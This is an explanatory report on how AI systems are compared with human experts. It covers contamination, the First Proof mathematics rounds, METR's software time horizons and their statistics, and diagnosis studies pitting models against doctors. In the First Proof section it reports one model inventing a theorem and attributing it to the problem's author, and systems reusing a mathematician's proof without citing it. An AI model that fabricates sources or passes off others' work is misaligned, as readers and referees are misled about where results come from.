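A person who has already seen a test question has an unfair advantage, but organisers can usually find out and correct for it. Epoch dropped a 24th problem from its competition because one of the participants had written it. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is harder to find and correct for because outsiders rarely know what was in that data.

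OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, which may have helped its o4-mini-medium model. However, in Epoch's preliminary tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five competition problems as o4-mini-medium, so the result can be explained without special access.

Models are more likely to have seen the questions in older public tests. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They then reworded 100 questions to refer to the key people and things indirectly. The average accuracy of six older models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, though GPT-4o's score did not fall. Memorisation could explain the drop, but the rewording may also have made the questions harder.

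In mathematics, it can be difficult to say what counts as contamination. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a spectrum. At one end, a model repeats a proof from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians do in much legitimate research.

### First Proof: mathematicians judge research-level proofs

The First Proof project asks AI systems for complete proofs instead of final answers, and mathematicians referee the proofs. To avoid contamination, it uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published.

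In a February 2026 pilot, the organisers posted ten such problems online and gave everyone a week to solve them. AI systems collectively solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. But there was no formal grading, some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and the organisers could not always tell how much a human had helped.

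*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every system themselves in the next round, in June. Contributors supplied problems with proofs of at most eight pages, promised not to work for AI companies during the project, and recorded in advance how novel and difficult they thought each problem was. They also tried the problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit. Those models solved none of the ten problems in the final set, and two other candidates were dropped because the answer followed quickly from existing literature. The final set therefore leaned towards problems that are hard for models, so a score of six out of ten does not mean that AI could prove 60% of the results a mathematician needs in a typical month.

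Four systems had 24 hours and one attempt. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a simple prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to divide up a problem and check the work. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard to grade the results, and two or three of them refereed each proof. They knew each system only by a random animal name. Each specialist received modest research funding, partly from donations by AI companies.

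Referees gave each proof one of four verdicts, as at a journal: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Revisions were minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without a second review. The top two verdicts counted as a pass.

| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
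| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems produced passing answers to seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed six and might have passed a seventh, but errors in OpenAI's service left it without an answer to a problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved. Momus also had technical trouble during its run.

The best work impressed the referees. On a problem about random processes that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, ProofCouncil found a different proof with a somewhat stronger intermediate result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of the same problem was wrong because it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found this error hard to spot. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem, attributed it to a paper by the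 problem's own author, and deduced the answer from it.

A pass did not mean that a journal would have accepted the paper, because referees had to rate any correct and comprehensible proof "minor revisions" or better, however bad its citations. All three systems that passed on a problem about Möbius bands closely followed an earlier proof by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. Two of them reused even the labels in his argument but never cited it.

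No mathematician took the test, although *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) presented the June result as a human victory. The 17 contributors had each solved problems in their own field, with no deadline. A problem could enter the set only if somebody had solved it, so the human score was bound to be ten out of ten. A fairer comparison would give one mathematician all ten problems and 24 hours, and it's hard to imagine that person passing six of them.

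The contributors' notes give a different kind of human baseline, the time each problem took, but it predicted the systems' results poorly. All four systems solved a topology problem that had taken its authors a few hours. But two systems also solved a problem that came out of four to five months of serious work on a larger conjecture, and none made substantial progress on one that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time.

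### The October round and open problems

First Proof (2026) reports that in October 2026 the best system, ProofCouncil, by then built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved none.

The organisers had changed the marking so that a system could lose points for a bad proof. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a mean of at least 0.5 counted as a solution. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted nothing for five of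 the problems. Siege solved three of the other five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results, since both the problems and the scoring were new. Still, the change in marking alone can't easily explain the rise from six to nine.

In October, referees graded exposition and attribution separately, and the systems did worse on these. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. First Proof plans its next round for January 2027.

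Developers have moved on to problems that no human has solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, out of about 4,000 problems its model had attempted. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and four other systems scored zero. The human score on both collections was zero at the start because only unsolved problems qualified.

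## Software tasks measured in human working time

Human working time predicts AI success much better in software than it did on First Proof's problems, where the time mathematicians had spent was a poor guide. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, uses human working time to measure AI progress. It times skilled people on computing tasks, then estimates an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system fails half the time.

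Unlike a percentage, a score in hours can keep rising as long as researchers can write longer tasks and measure how long people take to complete them, but by 2026 both the writing and the measuring had become hard.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three collections. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a limit of eight hours each. The team also wrote 66 tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, so that it could measure early models such as GPT-2. The collection therefore covers a huge range of difficulty:

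| Example task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

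People attempt the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the AI agents (systems that can run commands and act on the results), and a program scores every attempt. For each task, Kwa and colleagues discard the failed attempts and take the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and one very slow attempt raises it less than it would an ordinary average. They preferred it because it predicted the models' results better. Each agent tries each task about eight times.

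Finally, the team fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are numbers fitted to the agent's results. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 to 20 minutes reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 to 20 hours.

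OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, the curve predicts that o3 succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people 22 minutes and at 20% of those that take about nine hours. Across all the models, starting with GPT-2 at two seconds, the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days.

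In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors on how people misread time horizons. AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for five hours. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so it also doesn't mean that every task shorter than five hours can safely be handed over. A horizon applies only to the kind of task measured. With the same method, horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

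### Recruiting and paying the baseliners

David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, also led HCAST. HCAST has 189 tasks, of which Kwa and colleagues used 97. METR gathered 563 baselines for the full collection, which took more than 1,500 hours. The baseliners were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts in which people had used prohibited AI tools.

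METR paid baseliners for their time, up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. The speed bonus discouraged the slow work that hourly pay alone would have rewarded, but bonuses also gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks. For example, if success earns a $200 bonus, a stuck baseliner who sees a 20% chance of finishing within four more hours can expect $10 an hour in bonuses by staying. A new task with an 80% chance of success in two hours offers an expected $80 an hour, so it makes sense to give up or submit a quick guess. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme encouraged both.

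For RE-Bench, METR instead told baseliners to get the best score they could in eight hours, with no target to reach. This let METR compare people and agents at different time budgets. In the 2024 paper introducing the benchmark, Wijk and colleagues reported that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each side had two hours per problem. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. These agents found a first improvement quickly but gained much less from extra time, so a comparison at only one time budget could have made either side look far better.

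Kwa and colleagues count every RE-Bench problem as an eight-hour task when they calculate time horizons. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, so the threshold may be higher than unaided experts would have set.

METR's hours also measure how long a task takes a skilled newcomer to the project. To see how much familiarity matters, METR had its contractors attempt problems that maintainers had already fixed in one of its own code repositories. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. For an employer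 who wants to replace a programmer with years of experience on the same code, the relevant horizon is therefore likely to be much shorter than the published one.

### The failed attempts

The published human times come only from successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The paper gives two counts of total attempts, 558 and about 460, so between 38% and 49% of attempts did not contribute a time. Leaving these attempts out makes tasks look shorter than they are, because an attempt that fails after eight hours is evidence that the task is long.

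If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean of their times is 4 hours (the cube root of 64) and the arithmetic mean is about 4.7 hours (14/3). If a fourth person works for 8 hours without finishing, statisticians call that person's time censored, meaning that the observer knows only that finishing would have taken more than 8 hours.

A simple way to use the censored time is to assume that completion times follow an exponential distribution, in which a person still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour no matter how long they have worked. The best estimate of the mean is then the total time worked divided by the number of completions. The four people worked 2 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 22 hours and finished the task three times, so the estimated mean is 22/3, or 7.3 hours. The change to an arithmetic mean accounts for 0.7 hours of the increase from 4 to 7.3,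 and the failed attempt accounts for the other 2.7.

The estimate depends on why the fourth person stopped. If the eight-hour limit ended the attempt, 7.3 hours is reasonable. If the person had run out of ideas, they were probably less likely to finish in the next hour than the formula assumes, and the true mean is higher. If the person quit after half an hour for a better-paid task, the attempt adds almost nothing to the total, and the estimate falls to 14.5/3, or 4.8 hours. The incentive to quit is a problem partly because it causes many failures and removes most of the information they would have provided.

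Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts because some people lacked the expertise for a particular task and others seemed to give up because they were bored or interrupted. Such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for a machine. But the team accepts that counting only successes makes the human times too short, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Shorter human times mean shorter AI horizons, so this error makes the models look weaker than they are.

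### How far the numbers can be trusted

METR's error bars are wide. In its January note, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Other defensible methods would also change the estimate. Using arithmetic instead of geometric means would add about 25% to the human times, and hiring top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten them.

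*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and the confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

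The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios. If every human time is 40% too short, every horizon is too short by the same proportion. Correcting horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours gives 1.7, 3.3 and 6.7 hours, each still double the one before. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend, and over a long enough period even this has a small effect. The horizon grew about 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes. If the human times at the top of that range were too short by a factor of two, there would be 12.7 doublings and the doubling time would fall by about 8%.

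The same error affects claims about recent acceleration much more, because they rest on only a few doublings. Tom Cunningham of METR notes that most of the longer tasks have no measured baselines, so a consistent mistake in guessing their length could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could make the doubling time wrong. The available data could not settle whether this happened.

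In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the assumption in METR's formula that a given multiple of human time always represents the same gain in ability. In October, the two statisticians reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a curve that could bend. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results better than METR's on tasks held out from the fitting.

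The flat stretch may be partly due to how people spent their time. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So two tasks can differ in human time mainly because one has longer instructions, which would make little difference to a language model.

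Nguyen and Fithian focus on what the hours mean and do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They note that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are concentrated among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest systems.

### Are AI systems already more reliable than the baseliners?

Kwa and colleagues also used METR's formula to calculate a time horizon for people, counting their failed attempts as failures, and got about 1.5 hours. They had expected about 8 hours, since they were paying people to spend up to that long on a task. Taken at face value, the result means that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, was already more reliable than the professionals who set the baseline.

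Kwa and colleagues think 1.5 hours is artificially low, for the same reasons they dropped the failed attempts. People moved on when that paid better, and some had been given tasks outside their expertise. Skilled programmers usually finish a four-hour job when they have to.

But models also give up, and METR counts those attempts as failures. It examined 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and attributed 16 to abandoning the task too early. It seems inconsistent to excuse a person for quitting and treat the same behaviour in a model as a lack of ability. The best defence is that METR knows what gave its baseliners a reason to quit, and could remove that reason by paying them differently. Until someone repeats the baselines with pay that rewards persistence, the time horizon of a motivated professional is unknown, though it is probably well above 1.5 hours.

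The two figures are useful for different purposes. The 1.5-hour figure is a fair estimate of the human alternative for a company that hires contractors on METR's terms and has to accept whatever they submit, but it is far too low for one that wants to know what its own programmers could do if their jobs depended on it. The choice matters because, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes, engineers and business people often share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A 50% horizon measured against successful human attempts isn't enough to show that, because it doesn't include how often the workers fail.

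Newer models have made the dispute less important for this kind of software task. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which is longer than the 8 hours that Kwa and colleagues had expected of their baseliners. The lower end of the estimate's confidence interval was 5.3 hours, more than three times the baseliners' measured figure.

### Running out of long tasks

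The upper end of the same interval was 66 hours because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR had few very long tasks left that the model could not do. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. When a system fails at so few tasks, there is little data to determine where the fitted curve drops to 50% success, and a handful of results can move the estimate by days. METR (2026) had already expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

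Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that human time remains a good measure of difficulty for very long projects. Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, but a month-long project often consists of pieces that people can do separately, much as a school exam with a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks. An AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to manage far larger projects by dividing them up. Cunningham has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need, although such baselines would require hiring whole teams.

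In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The scale now depends even more on the estimators' judgment. If they estimate 60 hours for a task that would really take a person 30, every system that solves it gets too much credit, and there is no measured time to check the estimate against.

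The update also includes tasks that require judgment and that a program cannot easily score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kwa and colleagues had already found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on "messier" ones, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, although they were improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

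These results are a useful check on a chart built from automatically scored tasks, since developers can train models directly on problems that a program can mark. But they are harder to interpret than a failed software test. METR's researchers judged the designs as experts, so the result depends partly on what they find useful in their own work. Neither task has a natural length in hours either, because spending twice as long on a philosophical argument does not guarantee a better verdict.

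Measuring the long software tasks properly would be possible but expensive. Two baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours if everybody succeeded, more than the 2,529 hours Kwa and colleagues collected for their whole study. If half of the attempts failed after using the full time, METR would need about 6,400 hours to get two successes per task. At $160 an hour, including bonuses, recruitment and supervision, that would cost just over a million dollars. Each baseliner would also have to spend most of a working week on a single task, whereas METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot trial of people working with AI, required only eight hours of active work. Each task's human time would still be based on only two people, and on METR's earlier tasks one skilled person often took several times as long as another.

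## Medical diagnosis: AI systems against doctors

METR's baseliners worked much as programmers normally do, except that they couldn't use some AI tools. When Microsoft compared an AI system with doctors in 2025, the doctors could use almost none of the resources they would normally consult, and the cases were some of the most puzzling a medical journal had published. The system was about four times as accurate as the doctors. For a paper in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft also tested doctors who could look things up, which gives a rough idea of how much the restrictions had lowered the first group's accuracy.

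### A test in which every question has a price

Medical exam questions usually summarise the whole case and offer a few possible answers. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticises this format in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which participants have to ask for the facts and pay for them.

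The researchers used 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025 in the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series in which doctors reason through a real patient's illness before learning the diagnosis. Using consecutive cases kept the researchers from hand-picking them, but the journal had already selected the cases for their difficulty and teaching value.

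A participant starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat, swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and no improvement on antibiotics. They can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and provides only what the participant asks for. If the published case lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because in pilot runs people could tell from the reply "Not Available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but found that none gave away the diagnosis.

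Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and most tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023. The prices discourage participants from ordering every test. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. Microsoft's system asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right one for $795.

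That system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes one language model play five members of a medical panel. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks the others' work for consistency. The main experiments used o3 as the underlying model.

Another copy of o3 graded the final diagnoses from 1 to 5 against the published ones. A score of 4 or more counted as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. Using o3 to grade a system built on o3 could have favoured the system. To check, Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half of them made by doctors, and disagreed with the AI judge on only five. In four of the five, they thought the grading had been too strict.

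### What the doctors scored

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians used the same Gatekeeper as the AI systems and had no limit on time or tests, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

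| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The most accurate physician scored 41%, below GPT-4o. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the physicians and $3,000 for the budget version of MAI-DxO. These figures exclude any harm from wrong diagnoses.

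The AI scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent, which the team had kept aside during development. This difference probably didn't cause the gap in scores, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

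### The effect of taking away the doctors' tools

Nori and colleagues did not let the physicians use search engines, language models or any other outside source of medical information, because the cases are online and a search for the symptoms might have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have mixed AI help into the human score. But the ban also changed what the test measured, since practising doctors look things up, ask colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists. The researchers acknowledge that the physicians' score is therefore only a first approximation.

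EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 22% on the journal's cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Lifting the restriction on references therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, or a little under a quarter. That gain may be overstated if any of the physicians came across the published cases while searching.

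The other common objection is that the doctors were generalists working alone. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) calls it an important catch that they weren't specialists working together. Nori and colleagues had already addressed this in 2025, arguing that the cases span too much of medicine for anyone to expect a single doctor to master them all. They describe the system as combining a generalist's range with specialists' depth, and ask whether it should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

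Hiring specialists alone would not have settled this. Suppose the cases are spread evenly over ten specialties, and each specialist solves 60% of the cases in their own field and 15% of the rest. A specialist given every case would score 19.5% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15%), about the same as the generalists. If each case went to the right specialist, the score would be 60%. Most of a hospital's advantage in this example comes from referral, so a fair test of a hospital would have to include referrals, with their costs and delays.

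A team baseline would also require giving new patients to both the team and the AI system, including some whose illness the team may never identify. The journal's cases have known diagnoses only because somebody eventually found them, so the hospitals involved have a near-perfect record on these 304 patients, just as the mathematicians who contributed problems to First Proof had on their own problems.

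Nori and colleagues suggest that the system could be most useful to clinicians in remote or poorly funded clinics. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, because the realistic alternative there is a lone generalist. But such clinics mostly see common complaints, and none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. The researchers therefore could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when serious disease is rare. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, a system that catches 80% of such cases and wrongly reports a rare disease in 2% of everyone else will raise about 25 false alarms for every correct one.

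The *Science* paper partly addressed concerns about the choice of cases by adding more typical ones from an emergency-department database. EconoTimes reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and physicians 47%. The gap is smaller than on the journal's cases, but still too large for rare diseases alone to explain.

Little of this lead seems to depend on the simulated panel. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, states that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal's cases by itself, and that MAI-DxO added about four points while cutting the cost. With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised accuracy on those cases from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases the model scored about 85% with or without it.

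### Real emergency patients and two doctors

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with doctors on 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) listed possible diagnoses from the text in the patients' records at three points in each patient's stay, with more information each time. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked whether a list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "Can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

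| Stage of the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The numbers count cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The model's lead was largest at triage, when doctors know least about the patient, and was statistically significant at the first two stages. At admission, the model was two cases ahead of the better physician, who was seven ahead of the other. With two doctors in the sample, the study provides little evidence of how a typical emergency physician would do, and a third doctor could have moved the human average by several points.

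This design avoids the main objections to Microsoft's, because the patients were not chosen for being difficult and their records were not tidied into a story with a solution. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and who can go home, none of which the diagnostic score measures. The doctors also had to work from text, so they could not see how distressed a patient was or look at a scan. Existing studies suggest that AI models were more limited in reasoning about such evidence than about text, but nobody has yet tested how they compare with doctors on it.

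Brodeur and colleagues also compared an earlier version, o1-preview, with doctors' results from previous studies. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%. The median for doctors with their usual resources was 34%, so lack of access to references cannot explain that gap. On six older diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and the doctors 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant.

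### Grading how well a system reasons

Brodeur and colleagues also tested written reasoning, using 20 simulated cases from a teaching course. Two physicians scored how well the answers documented clinical reasoning, on a ten-point scale. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, attending physicians on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still training, on 16 of 72.

o1-preview scored close to the maximum on this scale, which leaves little room to show improvement in a later model. The scale also rewards written reasoning, which a language model readily produces, whereas a busy doctor may consider an alternative without writing it down. This objection applies less to a related measure, the share of diagnoses too dangerous to miss that appeared on the first list of possibilities for each case. The model's median was 92%, but its lead over the doctors was not statistically significant. There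 were at most 18 answers per group, so the study could have missed a real advantage. Still, the evidence that o1-preview explains its reasoning better than doctors is much stronger than the evidence that it overlooks fewer dangerous conditions.

### AMIE and the quality of conversation

In Microsoft's test, Nori and colleagues treated the Gatekeeper as an oracle about the patient and did not grade how politely anyone questioned it. Google tested AMIE, its research system for medical conversations, on communication as well as diagnosis. In the original study, published in *Nature* in 2025, trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios. They held text conversations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. Specialists graded the consultations, and the actors rated how the conversations had felt to them.

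AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the primary care doctors in text-chat consultations. The specialists also rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. Using both kinds of judge was a good idea, since specialists can tell whether a question was medically useful and the person answering can tell whether it was kind. But primary care doctors rarely meet patients by text chat. It removes voice, facial expressions and the physical examination, and it favours a system that produces long, well-phrased replies in seconds. AMIE's higher empathy ratings therefore apply to text chat, and may be a poor guide to how the same doctors come across in a consulting room. Google has since moved a step closer to in-person conditions with a version for simulated video consultations, introduced in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time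 clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026).

In October 2026 *The Lancet* published a study of AMIE with real patients in a primary care clinic (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). With only 98 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%.

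The study lacked a comparison group, so it cannot show whether doctors would have taken better or worse histories. It also took place at one hospital and received funding from Google's parent company. Yesil (2026) adds in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* that doctors still wrote better treatment plans. AMIE has strong results against doctors in simulated text chats, but the evidence that it outperforms them in a clinic is much weaker.

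### When doctors could no longer improve the answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, grades written replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. To get a human baseline, OpenAI asked some physicians to write replies on their own and others to improve replies from AI models. The physicians were able to improve replies from 2024 models, but on average their edits did not raise the scores of replies from April 2025 models.

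Replies that physicians write alone are a weak baseline here, for much the same reason as in AMIE's text chats. Doctors seldom write long messages to strangers, and scoring against a list of criteria favors replies that cover many points. Physicians editing the model's replies are a stronger baseline because they start with everything the model covered and only have to find something to add or correct. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the edits were worthless, though. Cutting three paragraphs of needless warnings might help a worried patient, but it doesn't raise the score unless a criterion rewards brevity.

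### Doctors' diagnoses as the answer key

Every accuracy score in this section depends on knowing what was wrong with the patient. The diagnoses in the journal's conference cases are fairly reliable, because laboratory or tissue evidence usually settles them. Diagnoses in ordinary hospital records are less reliable. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes tests of the system MIRA on patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The researchers used each patient's recorded primary diagnosis, procedures and medication as ground truth, along with the tests that staff had requested in the first 24 hours.

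Ten physicians, ranging from a newly licensed doctor to specialists with more than a decade of experience, worked on the cases under the same conditions as MIRA. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't correct errors in the hospital records used as the answer key. If the hospital missed a disease, a system that notices it is marked wrong and a doctor who also misses it is marked right, as can happen when a GPQA answer key is wrong. This penalty will grow as systems get better at finding diseases that doctors overlook.

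Later outcomes can show that an AI system detected a disease that doctors had missed. The magazine Reason describes a Mayo Clinic model that examined abdominal scans of people who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The model detected the disease an average of 475 days before clinicians did, and in some cases up to three years before. Each of these detections would have counted as a false alarm if the researchers had judged it against the records at the time of the scan instead of the patient's later diagnosis.

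Patient outcomes have limits as a reference too. A cancer eventually becomes apparent, but many infections clear up whether or not the doctor diagnosed them correctly, and a treatment that works for several diseases can hide a misdiagnosis. Doctors also tend to order further tests only for patients they suspect are ill, so a missed disease may never be recorded. To count a system's false alarms fairly, researchers need to follow people whom both the system and the doctors considered healthy, as well as those they disagreed about.

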